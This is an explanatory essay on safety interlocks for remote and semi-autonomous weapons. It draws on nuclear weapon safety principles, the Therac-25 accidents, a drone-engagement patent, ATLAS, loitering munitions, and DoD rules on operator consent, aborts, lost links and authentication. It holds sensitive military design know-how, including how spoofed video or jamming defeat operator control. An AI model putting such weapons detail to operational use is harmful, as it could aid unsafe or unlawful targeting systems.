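A fuze of this kind cannot distinguish an accidental launch from a deliberate one, because both produce the same acceleration. Designers of nuclear weapons had to confront this problem after January 24, 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it, neither of which exploded. Donnell (2011) points out in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that an accidental drop creates essentially the same environment as an intentional one. Later tests showed that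 wiring and switches behaved unpredictably in crash conditions. Engineers had assumed, for example, that a short circuit to ground would turn a bomb into a dud, but some short circuits made it more dangerous.

Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, responded with three principles:

- **Isolation** keeps energy that could set off the weapon away from the parts that need it. Barriers surround these parts and block the energy until the weapon receives the right signal.
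- **Incompatibility** means that the barriers respond only to energy or information that an accident is very unlikely to produce. One example is the "unique signal", a specially designed message that shows that a human intends to use the weapon.
- **Inoperability** means that a vital part, the "weak link", fails permanently under extreme conditions such as a fire. The weak link has to fail before the barriers do, so that the weapon is already dead when energy gets through.

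The Department of Energy requires the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to be at most one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million in each accident. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signals that enable it. No one could run enough crash and fire tests to show that a weapon meets these limits, so Sandia's designers use passive parts whose behavior follows from basic physics, such as the temperature at which a material melts. Weaver, a Sandia engineer, says this lets them claim such low probabilities with only limited testing. The claim then depends on whether the designers understood the physics and whether the factory built the parts as designed.

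The accident record is weaker evidence for Sandia's approach than it seems. Donnell counts 32 accidents in the history of American nuclear weapons, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. But Goldsboro and the other crashes he describes happened before Sandia developed its approach through the 1970s and 1980s, so the approach can't explain why those crashes caused no nuclear detonation.

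Isolation and incompatibility also work well for a missile on a drone. The power barrier isolates the igniter, and the consent signal can have a form that a short circuit or random noise is unlikely to produce. Inoperability helps less, because a fire can set off conventional explosives directly even if the firing circuit no longer works.

### When barriers fail together

Suppose a missile has two barriers, and each one fails to do its job in one mission out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same mission is

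0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. This is why designers use several modest barriers, since building one nearly perfect barrier is much harder.

Now suppose that 5% of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables the other barrier too. The chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.001, and the remaining 95% of failures are independent as before. The total is

(0.05 × 0.001) + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

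or about 5 in 100,000. This is some fifty times worse than the designers hoped. In the Department of Defense's risk table, a potentially fatal mishap with this probability counts as Remote, and its risk is Serious.

Shared causes account for almost all of the new figure. If the designers add a third barrier with the same weakness, the chance that all three fail is still about 5 in 100,000. They gain more by reducing the weakness. If they cut the shared causes from 5% to 1%, two barriers fail together in about 1.1 missions per 100,000.

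The 5% is only an illustration. For a new weapon, the true share is hard to estimate, because common-cause failures are rare and often involve something the designers did not think of. Typical causes include:

- a power supply or sensor that serves both barriers
- heat, water, vibration or a lightning strike that reaches both
- a manufacturing defect in a batch of identical switches
- the same software routine or the same mistaken requirement in both designs
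- a mechanic who makes the same error on both

The same list suggests remedies such as separate power supplies and switches from different makers. Brewer, also of Sandia, recommends layers of safety features with independent causes of failure. For weapons on unmanned systems, the Department of Defense calls for at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch by itself. It also suggests storing safety data in more than one area of memory and comparing the copies before use. This catches one corrupted copy, but not a wrong value entered in both.

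### Carrying a barrier across a radio link

In a crewed vehicle, a wire can connect the gunner's arming switch to the gun, but the operator of a remote weapon has only a radio link, which carries data. A patent, *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (2024), describes how a physical switch at the operator's desk can control a physical barrier in an armed robotic vehicle.

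The design has matching hardware units at both ends of the link between the operator's desk and the vehicle. The desk unit reads the arming switch, and the vehicle unit reproduces its setting as an electrical signal to the weapon's fire-control system. The two units form a closed loop, and the system constantly monitors the link. If the link drops or develops a serious error, the interlock blocks firing. The system also measures the actual state of the arming circuit on the vehicle and shows it to the operator.

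An engagement goes through these steps:

1. The operator activates the vehicle's automatic mode, which sends an activation signal to the fire-control system.
2. Software on the vehicle scans for threats and locks on to one.
3. The software asks the operator for approval, and sends information such as still images and a map that shows the target and friendly forces.
4. The operator approves by sending the arming signal through the hardware barrier, and chooses whether to arm the gun or the missile.
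5. The software checks that it has kept its lock on the target, that the approval arrived in time, and that the system has remained stable.
6. The software notifies the operator and sends a trigger signal.

The weapon fires only if the activation, arming and trigger signals are all present. In this design, the operator therefore approves firing and arms the weapon in a single act, so the choice of control at the desk is especially important.

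The patent claims that two additional units will prevent unintended firing whatever error occurs. This assumes that the units fail independently, but all three signals end in the same fire-control system, and the activation and arming signals reach it through the same control unit on the vehicle. Before accepting the claim, a safety engineer would need to know how often a fault in one of these shared parts could affect more than one signal. The hardware barrier also depends on authentication in the radio protocol to reject false messages.

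Software also controls where the weapon points. The patent's description says it is "paramount" that the weapon engages the same target that the operator approved, but software performs the checks for this. If the tracker switches from the rocket launcher to a passing truck and the software doesn't detect the error, the arming signal remains valid and the hardware barrier doesn't stop the shot.

The design does not fully follow the Department of Defense guide's recommendation to keep AI away from the trigger. The threat-detection software typically uses neural networks and runs on the same server that sends the trigger signal. The hardware barrier limits the consequences because the server cannot supply the arming signal.

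### The Therac-25 accidents

The best-documented case of software replacing hardware interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated the accidents. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), is based on lawsuits, government files and company letters.

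| Date | Clinic | Injury |
|---|---|---|
| June 3, 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | A woman lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| July 26, 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | A woman's hip was so badly damaged that she would have needed a replacement; she died of her cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | A woman needed surgery and skin grafts, and recovered with minor disability |
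| March 21, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | A man lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and died of complications five months later |
| April 11, 1986 | Tyler, Texas | A man suffered brain damage and died three weeks later |
| January 17, 1987 | Yakima, Washington | A patient had a much more severe reaction than the first Yakima patient |

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Estimates for the first Tyler patient run from 16,500 to 25,000.

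The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a filter then spread the rays out. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it could hit the patient almost undiminished. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied on software checks.

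In Tyler, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready. After the first shot in March, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the one she had requested, so she resumed the treatment, and the beam hit the patient again. A memorandum from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that the software gave no warning when radiation exceeded what the dose sensors could measure, which probably explains the low reading.

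The Therac-20 contained the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began using it. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the error, and that the protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on. Because the same error killed patients in Texas, the Chicago case is unusually direct evidence for hardware interlocks, although the two machines differed in other respects.

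AECL's safety analysis had not revealed the danger. In 1983 the company drew up a fault tree that left out programming errors, reasoning that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion, without justification. After the Hamilton accident, AECL blamed a faulty position switch, changed it, and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at Yakima later cited this claim as a reason they had not believed that their first patient's burns came from the machine.

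An independent consultant hired after the Hamilton accident recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, and Canadian regulators asked for one in November 1985. AECL did not install it then. In February 1987, after the sixth overdose, the company announced changes that, Leveson and Turner report, included a position sensor for the turntable and a hardware circuit that shuts off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. The circuit protects against a wide range of software errors because it measures the radiation itself and works without identifying the error.

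Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on one coding error, or on software alone. AECL's poor testing and slow response to reports of injuries also contributed, and fixing individual errors did not make the machine safe. Leveson adds in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Such a backup can fail along with the software it should guard against.

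## How the operator approves and aborts an engagement

The consent barrier in a weapon's firing path opens when it receives a valid signal from the operator's approval control, even if she sent the signal by accident or had a different vehicle in mind. The approval control therefore has to ensure that she approves deliberately and that her approval applies to the vehicle she intends. The abort control has to let her cancel the engagement while the weapon can still respond.

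### What a consent control has to do

Consent should take a deliberate act, because people bump controls and tap the wrong part of a screen. NASA similarly requires designers of space systems to show, through an analysis of human error, that the system can tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe, even if one part has already failed. A drone that launches a missile on a single tap would fail this test. Two different actions, such as lifting a guard and then squeezing a switch, give better protection than two taps on the same spot, which an impatient operator can make by accident. Neither arrangement protects against an operator who performs both actions out of habit.

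The approval must also name one target. Suppose the software is following the rocket launcher and a fuel truck, and confuses them as they pass each other. If the operator's signal means only "yes", the missile will go to whichever vehicle the software is following when the signal arrives. A safer message identifies the target, the missile and the image the operator was looking at. The Department of Defense suggests in its Precepts Guide for unmanned systems that target selection include a time stamp, which would let the weapon reject a "yes" to an outdated picture.

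The display then has to show the operator which target she approved. Otherwise, if she touched the truck when she meant the launcher, she may not learn of the mistake until the missile hits. As with the arming status, the display should show what the weapon received, not just repeat her command. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the interface to give transparent feedback on the system's status and to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

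Approvals should expire. Without a time limit, an approval that the operator gave while the road was empty still permits a launch when a bus has caught up with the launcher. The Department of Defense recommends an expiration time that suits the mission, but gives no figure. Designers can work out a limit for a particular scene. If the bus is 200 meters behind and gaining 10 meters every second, it will reach the launcher in 20 seconds. If the missile takes 8 seconds to arrive, it has to leave within 12 seconds to hit before the bus gets there:

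validity time < (gap ÷ closing speed) − flight time

A safe margin would make the limit even shorter, because the blast reaches beyond the launcher. Nobody can do this calculation for every vehicle near a target, so a program would probably set default limits for different surroundings, with a much shorter one for a busy road than for parked aircraft on an airfield. If the limit is very short, though, an operator who has to renew the same approval every few seconds may stop looking at the picture.

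The approval should also lapse if the software loses the vehicle or its track changes abruptly, since the operator approved only that vehicle. Delayed radio messages create a similar problem, because an approval might reach the missile after the operator has moved on to something else. The guide advises designers to consider limiting how long, and how many times, the system will treat an undelivered message as valid.

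Finally, the control has to record each decision. If the missile hits the fuel truck, investigators need to know whether the operator approved the truck or approved the launcher and the missile went astray. The first error suggests a problem with the display or her training, and the second a problem with the tracker or the missile. The record should therefore include the image as she saw it. It should also include refusals, because a crew that keeps rejecting the same kind of recommendation has probably found a fault in the software.

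### The Army's ATLAS prototype

ATLAS, an AI targeting aid for armored vehicles, gives the crew a list of "objects of interest", according to US Army engineers cited in Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019). Crew members can add to the list, delete items or turn the system off. When they choose an object, ATLAS points the gun at it, and the gunner looks through the sights before deciding whether to fire. Bob Stephan, the project officer, said a soldier has to press a palm switch before the firing pin can reach the weapon.

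A Breaking Defense reporter (2020) later tried a prototype at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The reporter disengaged a safety and tapped a target on a touchscreen, and an uncrewed turret 20 yards away swung its 50 mm cannon toward the target. Firing would have required pressing one more button, which the Army had not enabled for reporters. Forty-four soldiers had tried the system since August 2020, also without live ammunition.

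The design separates selecting a target from firing at it, and the view through the sights lets the gunner catch a wrong selection. But the tap also determined the ammunition, which was a burst of exploding shells for infantry and a single armor-piercing round for a vehicle. If the software mislabels an object, the gunner may approve the right target with the wrong ammunition, unless the display makes the choice obvious. Neither account describes a time limit on approvals or a record of them.

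It is also unclear whether the 2020 prototype kept the physical barrier, because it replaced the traditional switches and scopes with a touchscreen. A palm switch that holds back the firing pin is a hardware interlock, but a fire button on a screen is an interlock only if its signal reaches the gun without depending on the targeting software.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected that the Army could easily remove the approval step, and called ATLAS "lethal autonomy in all but name". He has a point about the engineering, since a motor could press even a mechanical palm switch, as Breaking Defense notes. Bruce Jette, then the Army's acquisition chief, told the publication that the service might explore a less hands-on form of control in the future. But the same objection applies to almost any powered weapon with a targeting computer, and the safeguard against removing the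 approval step is a procedural one, the Department of Defense's senior review, which has exemptions.

The Army's plans for crews could weaken consent even if the trigger stays the same. Breaking Defense reports that the Army wanted AI to let one person do the jobs of both commander and gunner. In a two-person crew, one can catch the other's mistake, but this check is lost if the same person proposes and approves the shot. The Department of Defense gives an example of such a check, in which a controller asks permission to fire on friendly forces and a superior recognizes them and refuses.

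### Consent compared with veto

An operator is "in the loop" if the weapon fires only with her consent, and "on the loop" if it fires unless she vetoes the engagement in time. A semi-autonomous weapon requires consent because its operator has to select the target. If software picks a vehicle and starts a ten-second countdown that the operator can stop, the software has selected the target. The weapon is then an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, even if she watches every countdown closely.

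A semi-autonomous weapon can still let the operator veto an attack after she has selected the target. For example, if she has approved an attack on a rocket launcher and the machine times the shot, the display could count down to firing and give her a last chance to stop it.

A veto needs a faster and more reliable link than consent does, because the crew may lose a shot if their approval arrives late, but a late veto can't stop a missile that has already launched.

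Manufacturers now offer both methods in one weapon. The Army's LASSO program is buying loitering munitions, small armed drones that circle near a target area before attacking. Budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army requesting more than $120M for LASSO kamikaze drones in fiscal 2025* describe them as "semi-autonomous (human-in-the-loop)". One candidate is Damocles, made by the American company Textron, which announced a prototype agreement with the Army in February 2026. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army awards prototype agreement to Textron for Damocles loitering munition* (2026) reports that it can make "autonomous or human-in-the-loop" strikes. If "autonomous" here means that Damocles can choose its own targets, and the Army fields it with that mode, the approval rule for two-mode weapons would class it as autonomous, although the budget documents describe the program's munitions as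 semi-autonomous.

### When software gives the consent

The Department of Defense's precept on firing lets a "control entity", which may be software, consent to firing in the operator's place under criteria that the operator has set or verified. These criteria can include a place, a time, an event or a successful change in the system's state. The guide states a preference for human control of firing, but it also gives an example in which launch counts as authorization to fire. An operator could therefore check criteria that someone else wrote, launch a drone and take no further part in the attack.

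This can still be semi-autonomous control if the criteria describe the operator's own selection. For example, they might limit the drone to four specific launchers parked in one field, and expire after ten minutes. But criteria such as "any rocket launcher in this valley" describe a type of target, and the software decides which individual vehicles to attack. The precept does not make this distinction itself, but refers readers to the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which the 2023 version replaced.

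Other parts of the guide are stricter. When an algorithm recommends targets, a human operator must approve the engagement. The guide also advises against AI control of engagement and firing functions. Together, these passages seem to allow only simple, predictable software that checks whether the operator's conditions have been met.

Such software performs a deterministic check that engineers can verify, but without a rule about buses, it will allow an engagement while a bus is driving past.

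### How much time the operator has

The strongest reason to let software approve an engagement, or to give the operator only a veto, is lack of time. Suppose a crew defending a base detects an object on radar 20 km away, closing at 300 meters per second, and has to engage it before it comes within 3 km. The object covers that 17 km in about 57 seconds. If tracking, link delay and the movement of the launcher take 15 seconds, the operator has about 42 seconds to decide. If four objects arrive together and she judges them one after another, she has about 10 seconds for each.

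In general, the time for each decision is

*t* = [(*D* − *R*)/*v* − *L*] / *n*

where *D* is the distance at detection, *R* is the distance by which the crew must engage, *v* is the closing speed, *L* is the total of the fixed delays, and *n* is the number of objects for each operator. The formula assumes that the delays occur once. If the launcher needs extra time to turn toward each object, the crew has to subtract that as well.

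| Change to the example with four objects | Time for each decision |
|---|---|
| No change | 10 seconds |
| Detect the objects at 25 km | 15 seconds |
| Cut the fixed delays from 15 to 10 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Allow engagement as late as 2 km | 11 seconds |
| Add a second operator and split the objects | 21 seconds |
| Approve all four as one group | 42 seconds for the single decision |
| The objects fly twice as fast | 3 seconds |

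Designers control everything in the table except the speed. Faster electronics have a limited effect because the objects' flight takes up most of the time. Earlier detection helps more, but hills and the horizon limit how far away a ground radar can detect objects. Allowing later engagement leaves less room for a second attempt and drops debris closer to the base. A second operator doubles the time, as long as the display prevents both operators from working on the same object.

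Approving the objects as a group saves the most time, and a semi-autonomous weapon may work this way if they form a specific target group. But if one of the four objects is a light airplane that strayed into the area, the operator's single approval also covers the airplane.

An object moving at about 1,130 meters per second crosses the 17 km in 15 seconds. The fixed delays take up all of that time, so no change to the display can give the operator time to consent to engaging an object that fast.

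The choice between consent and veto determines what happens to the objects that the operator does not have time to judge. If she needs 15 seconds for each of the four, she can finish only two. Under consent, the weapon does not fire at the other two, and they may hit the base. Under veto, it fires at both although nobody has checked them.

*Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right* (2018), an opinion article in The National Interest, concludes that neither method works in time-critical combat. It proposes a "human-starts-the-loop" approach, in which people decide beforehand under what conditions the weapon will attack. For drone strikes, where operators have minutes or hours, the article accepts only a human in the loop.

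The arithmetic supports this argument for very fast or massed attacks, but not for every defensive engagement. Forty-two seconds may well be enough to judge one object, especially if the crew has been watching the area. Conditions set in advance have the same weakness as other software consent, because the light airplane may meet all of them.

Crews may also spend the time that automation saves on more targets. A US Army video, *Army Test-Drives Advanced Targeting System*, promotes ATLAS as letting crews engage three targets in the time they normally need for one. In the formula, the software reduces *L*, but the crew then increases *n*. How commanders use the system determines whether the gunner gets more time to look through the sights.

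### Aborting an engagement

An abort has to stop everything that could still lead to the attack. If it only halts the drone's movement, a fire message the operator has just sent may still launch the missile. The Department of Defense therefore recommends that designers list the functions an abort can stop and include them in the abort command. The system should then move to a safe state automatically and alert the operator. For the drone, that might mean cutting power to the firing circuits while the aircraft keeps flying. The abort should also cancel the operator's earlier consent, so that the attack cannot restart without a new decision.

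The guide calls for an override separate from the AI software, so that the software cannot block it. The abort command may also need its own path to the weapon, because one fault could otherwise disable both normal control and the abort. If one drone in a swarm does not respond to a group command, the operator should be able to abort that drone individually.

Designers have to balance speed against the risk of accidental use. In one of the guide's examples, a "kill/abort switch" takes two independent actions in a fixed order. That makes sense for a command that destroys the drone. For calling off one attack, a single action seems better, because a delay can get people killed, while an accidental abort usually results only in a missed shot. Putting the control in the same place on every system also helps operators find it quickly when they switch drones.

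The guide's operational precept calls for the ability to abort only "if appropriate and feasible", and for many weapons aborting stops being feasible at a definite moment.

| Weapon | What an abort can do after the first shot or launch | Point of no recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gun | Stop the rest of the burst | When each round leaves the barrel |
| Fire-and-forget missile without a data link | Nothing | Launch |
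| Missile or torpedo that takes commands in flight | Turn the weapon away, or destroy it if the design allows | When the link ends, or when too little time remains |
| Loitering munition with a working link | Cancel the attack and send the munition back to circling | Late in the final dive |

The Department of Defense's directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser- or wire-guided ones, although these can be among the easiest to divert. An operator holding a laser spot on a vehicle can move the spot to empty ground. According to The National Interest, some torpedoes become autonomous when the operator cuts the wire, which ends her control.

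Loitering munitions give the operator the most time. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army selects Textron Damocles strike drone* points out that, unlike traditional missiles, they can stay in the air while they await confirmation. But once a munition begins its final dive, the operator can stop it only until some seconds before impact. If the video reaches her one second late, she takes 1.5 seconds to react, her command takes half a second to arrive, and the munition needs two seconds to pull out of its dive, then an abort takes five seconds. At 60 meters per second, the munition travels 300 meters in that time. If a child runs toward the target when the munition is 200 meters away, the operator will see the child on her screen but cannot prevent the strike.

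An interface could mark this point, for example with a countdown to the last moment the operator can abort, so that she knows when to take her final careful look.

After an abort, the munition still carries a warhead and will eventually run out of power, so it also needs a safe place to go. The Department of Defense recommends that operators be able to set alternative recovery points before or during a mission, including places where a system can safely land or destroy itself. Self-destruction should not leave unexploded munitions behind. A missile already in flight cannot land, so the safest option may be to detonate it over empty ground, though there may be none within reach in a crowded city.

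### Intervention as a design requirement

Researchers in AI design have begun to treat the ability to intervene as a requirement in its own right. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, defines an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, which then resumes. An emergency stop shuts the process down, and people hesitate to use it because reversing it can be slow and costly.

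Herrmann's main example is the automatic brake in a truck. When a car merges closely in front, the system may brake unnecessarily, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it back on. He proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time. The system then turns itself back on and signals that it is active.

He also lists requirements for the interface. Users need enough information to decide whether and how to step in, and controls they can reach quickly. They should be able to tell when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control throughout. They should be able to end an intervention quickly and, if necessary, undo its effects. The system should document each intervention so that people can later judge whether it was appropriate.

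Most of this list suits weapons, but automatic resumption can be dangerous. A reasonable rule is to let restrictions return automatically but require the operator to approve firing again. If she stops an attack because she has seen a bus, the weapon must not resume it a minute later based on her earlier approval. If she temporarily suspends a no-fire zone to defend her own unit, the zone should come back without her having to remember it, as in the truck example.

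Herrmann bases his requirements on general design principles and practical examples. He acknowledges that they do not come from empirical studies, and that no complete intervention interface of the kind he proposes exists yet. Laboratory tests are difficult because interventions deal with rare problems that researchers cannot easily anticipate or reproduce. His list therefore gives designers useful questions, but it is not evidence that an operator with such an interface will intervene when she should.

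He also argues that many employees will reject an AI system's output only if their workplace protects or encourages that decision. In the military, an operator who aborts a valid strike may let a rocket launcher escape and fire on her own side. If her commanders punish every mistaken abort, she has a strong reason to let doubtful attacks continue.

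## How the command link can fail and what the weapon must then do

The operator of a remote weapon approves and aborts attacks over a radio link, and she relies on images sent over the same link to make those decisions. The link may go dead, or deliver messages late, damaged or out of date. It may carry orders from an unauthorized person, or leave it unclear which of two operators is in charge. An enemy may also falsify the images she sees without interfering with her commands.

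A well-designed interlock keeps the missile on the drone through most of these failures, because it releases the missile only with valid, recent consent. Designers still have to decide what the drone does next and what happens to a weapon already launched.

### When the link goes dead

The Department of Defense's Precepts Guide for unmanned systems gives several examples of what can happen when a system loses its link. In one, a ground vehicle keeps rolling down a slope and hits people or other vehicles. In another, a system enters an unknown mode and crashes or returns with its weapons armed. Under the guide, a system that loses its link should therefore enter a predetermined safe state, or at least one with acceptable risk, while it tries to restore contact.

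The right state for a weapon that has lost its command link depends on where the weapon is. A parked vehicle can cut power to its gun and stay still, as long as its brakes hold without power. An aircraft that shut down its motors would fall, possibly onto people, so it has to make its weapons safe and keep flying. Many munitions can't return once they are in flight. They can only continue, turn away or destroy themselves, and explosives or debris will come down somewhere in each case.

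| Response to a lost link | Where it works best | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and stay put | Parked ground vehicle | The enemy may capture the vehicle, and troops nearby lose its protection |
| Hold fire and loiter | Aircraft with fuel to spare | The aircraft uses up fuel, perhaps within range of enemy guns |
| Hold fire and return | Aircraft with a clear route to a recovery point | It may collide with other aircraft, or endanger the ground crew if a weapon is still armed |
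| Continue against the approved target | Munition already in flight and still tracking the target | Nobody can stop it if a bus arrives |

An aircraft can combine these responses by loitering first and then returning. The time it can afford to wait is

loiter time = fuel remaining − flight time to the recovery point − reserve

where all three are in minutes. With fuel for 60 minutes, a 35-minute flight home and a 10-minute reserve, the drone can circle for 15 minutes. If the result is negative, it can't get home safely and needs a closer recovery point. The guide notes that missions may go beyond the point of safe return, and advises planners to consider the remaining fuel when choosing alternatives.

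Designers also have to decide how long the signal must be missing before the weapon treats the link as lost. A drone flying at 40 meters per second covers 80 meters in 2 seconds and 1.2 kilometers in 30. If it turned for home after 2 seconds without a signal, every hill that briefly blocked the link could end a mission. If the operator's approvals stayed valid for 30 seconds without a signal, the drone could launch a missile that the operator had been trying to stop. Approvals and the return home can have separate time limits, so that approvals expire after a couple of seconds and the drone turns for home after a minute or more.

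A weapon that loses its link and continues against an approved target still fits the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, since the operator selected that target. Before launch, holding fire is usually the better default, because the operator normally loses only a chance to fire. After launch, turning the missile away may be more dangerous than letting it continue, for example if the target is a launcher on an empty road with villages on either side. This holds only while the missile is still tracking the launcher. If it loses track, it should end the attack in the least harmful way it can.

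### Why a remote stop cannot be the only stop

A stop command can't reach the weapon if the link is down. A separate command path for the abort protects against a fault in the main one, but a mountain or a powerful jammer may block both. The guide acknowledges that an operator will sometimes be unable to take control.

Weapons therefore need onboard limits. The simplest one before launch is a consent barrier that closes when its signal stops. After launch, the munition can have a time limit, a boundary around the target area, and a requirement to keep an unbroken track.

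A time limit alone may still let a munition travel far. One that flies at 60 meters per second for up to 90 seconds can cover 5.4 kilometers, so a boundary a few hundred meters from the target restricts it much more. But a boundary works only if the munition can determine its position, and the guide lists loss of satellite navigation among the hazards designers should plan for.

If a weapon holds fire whenever it loses contact, an enemy can prevent the attack by blocking the link. Armies that expect heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason to want weapons that can continue an attack without the link.

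### Late, damaged and outdated messages

Approvals should expire, but it would be dangerous to let aborts expire too. If an abort arrives five seconds late and the missile is still on the drone, the drone should obey it. At worst, the late abort cancels a newer attack that the operator wanted, and she has to approve that attack again.

Delay also affects what the operator sees. If her video is two seconds old, a bus traveling at 15 meters per second is already 30 meters farther along than it appears. A frozen picture is worse, because an empty road looks the same in a frozen image as in a live one. The system can display the image's age or refuse an approval based on an image that is too old, but neither measure shows her what is on the road now.

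Radio noise can alter a message in transit, so the sender usually attaches a check value calculated from the message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, an uncrewed aircraft does not detect a corrupted message, its software becomes unstable and the aircraft fails. In another, engineers remove an aircraft's remote-control function without realizing that this also removes the verification of all its communications.

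The guide recommends that a system refuse an invalid command, report the failure and enter a fail-safe condition. Refusing a damaged fire command is safe, but refusing a damaged abort may let the attack continue unless the fail-safe condition also stops it or the operator finds out in time to resend the abort. The weapon should therefore acknowledge what it receives. If the acknowledgment is lost, the operator still doesn't know whether the abort got through, and the weapon's onboard limits have to protect the people near the target.

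### Orders from an unauthorized party

An unauthorized sender may also give the weapon well-formed orders. In one of the guide's examples, an intruder takes over an uncrewed boat and orders it to ram its own host ship. The guide also warns about systems that take orders from other autonomous systems, so the intruder need not be a person.

A weapon can protect itself with four checks and records:

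- **Authentication** shows that a message came from a holder of the right secret key. The control station uses the key to calculate a code from the message, and the weapon verifies the code. Anyone without the key should be unable to create a valid message or change one unnoticed.
- **Freshness** shows that the message is new. A recording of yesterday's command would still carry a valid code, so each message also needs a protected counter or time stamp. The weapon rejects messages that are too old or that it has already received.
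- **Authority** concerns what the sender may do. A maintenance computer may hold a genuine key and have no right to arm a missile. The guide wants systems to accept commands only from the person or software in control, and to carry out only those that are valid.
- **Logging** preserves each command, its sender, its time and the weapon's response. Rejected commands belong in the log too, because a series of them may reveal an attack or a faulty clock.

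These measures can't detect an enemy who has captured a working control station, or an authorized operator who gives an unwise or unlawful order. The unit can cancel a captured station's key, but a weapon out of contact won't receive the cancellation. The guide suggests that abnormal control should trigger a fail-safe condition, in which the controller may have to authenticate again.

While authentication protects messages, anti-tamper design protects the weapon from people with physical access to it. Drones crash and munitions fail to explode, so an enemy will eventually recover some. Anti-tamper features are meant to make it hard to study the technology, extract the keys or alter the hardware and software. They matter for interlocks because someone who modifies a barrier doesn't need to forge a command. Anti-tamper features can also cause harm if they react at the wrong moment, and the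 guide lists their proper control among the protections against unintended engagements.

In the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense requires confidence that weapons will work against adversaries who adapt and take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", which would include jamming. Programs must repeat cyber tests as they develop a weapon, and watch after fielding for changes that could make interference easier. AI functions must withstand spoofing, in which an enemy sends false signals that look genuine. An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if the expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. The directive gives no figure for how much jamming a weapon must withstand, and leaves such details to programs and testers.

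### Attacks on the operator's picture

In another of the guide's examples, an attacker compromises the video from an uncrewed boat and uses it to give a ship's crew false information about threats. This may lead the crew to give the wrong commands, even though the attacker doesn't alter the commands themselves.

Suppose an enemy falsifies the drone's video to hide the bus behind the rocket launcher. The operator looks carefully, sees only the launcher on the road and approves the attack. Her message is authentic, fresh and addressed to the right missile, so every barrier opens as designed, and the missile hits the launcher with the bus nearby. Authentication should catch a forged approval, but the interlock accepts a genuine one even when it is based on false video.

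Designers can authenticate the video and position data in the same way as the commands. This shows only that the picture came from the drone's camera, so the operator can still be misled if the camera is filming a decoy. Designers can also let the operator compare the picture with data from another sensor, ideally one on a different aircraft with its own link.

False data can also reach the interlock directly. If the drone's position data is wrong, its direction barrier may give clearance in the wrong place.

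Investigators may blame the operator after such an attack, because the log contains her valid approval. If the drone stores its original video and the control station stores what she saw, investigators can compare the two. This works only if someone recovers the drone or it transmits the video before it is lost.

### Handing over control

Operators sometimes transfer control of a weapon to each other during a mission. They may do this because the drone is flying beyond the range of one control station, the crew is overloaded, or the station is under attack. Confusion during the handover can leave two people sending conflicting commands, or nobody in control because each thinks the other is.

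One operator should therefore keep "positive and active control" throughout, according to the Department of Defense's guide. If the operators are in different places, the handover goes as follows:

1. The two operators establish two-way contact.
2. The incoming operator receives all the data needed to run the system.
3. The outgoing operator stays in control until there is confirmation that the data arrived.
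4. The outgoing operator then tells the incoming one to take control.

The link can also fail during a handover between operators. If the last message is lost, the outgoing operator may think the handover is complete while the incoming one is still waiting. Adding more confirmations doesn't fully solve this, because the last one can always be lost too. A practical solution is for the weapon to keep the only official record of which station controls it, accept commands only from that station, and report the record to both stations. If it can reach neither, it treats the link as lost.

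A pending approval should lapse at handover, since the incoming operator did not give it. She also needs time to understand the scene. Confirming that she received the data doesn't establish that she has noticed a bus her colleague had been watching for five minutes.

According to the guide, a faulty control station may prevent an orderly transfer, in which case another operator has to take over if possible. This takeover needs especially strong authentication because it resembles an intrusion from the weapon's side.

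### The 2012 and 2023 rules

The Department of Defense's original Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, had a specific rule for lost links. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, with "degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorized human operator had not already selected. An administrative update in 2017 left the rule unchanged, but the 2023 edition does not contain it.

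| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link | It must not select and engage new targets | No specific rule |
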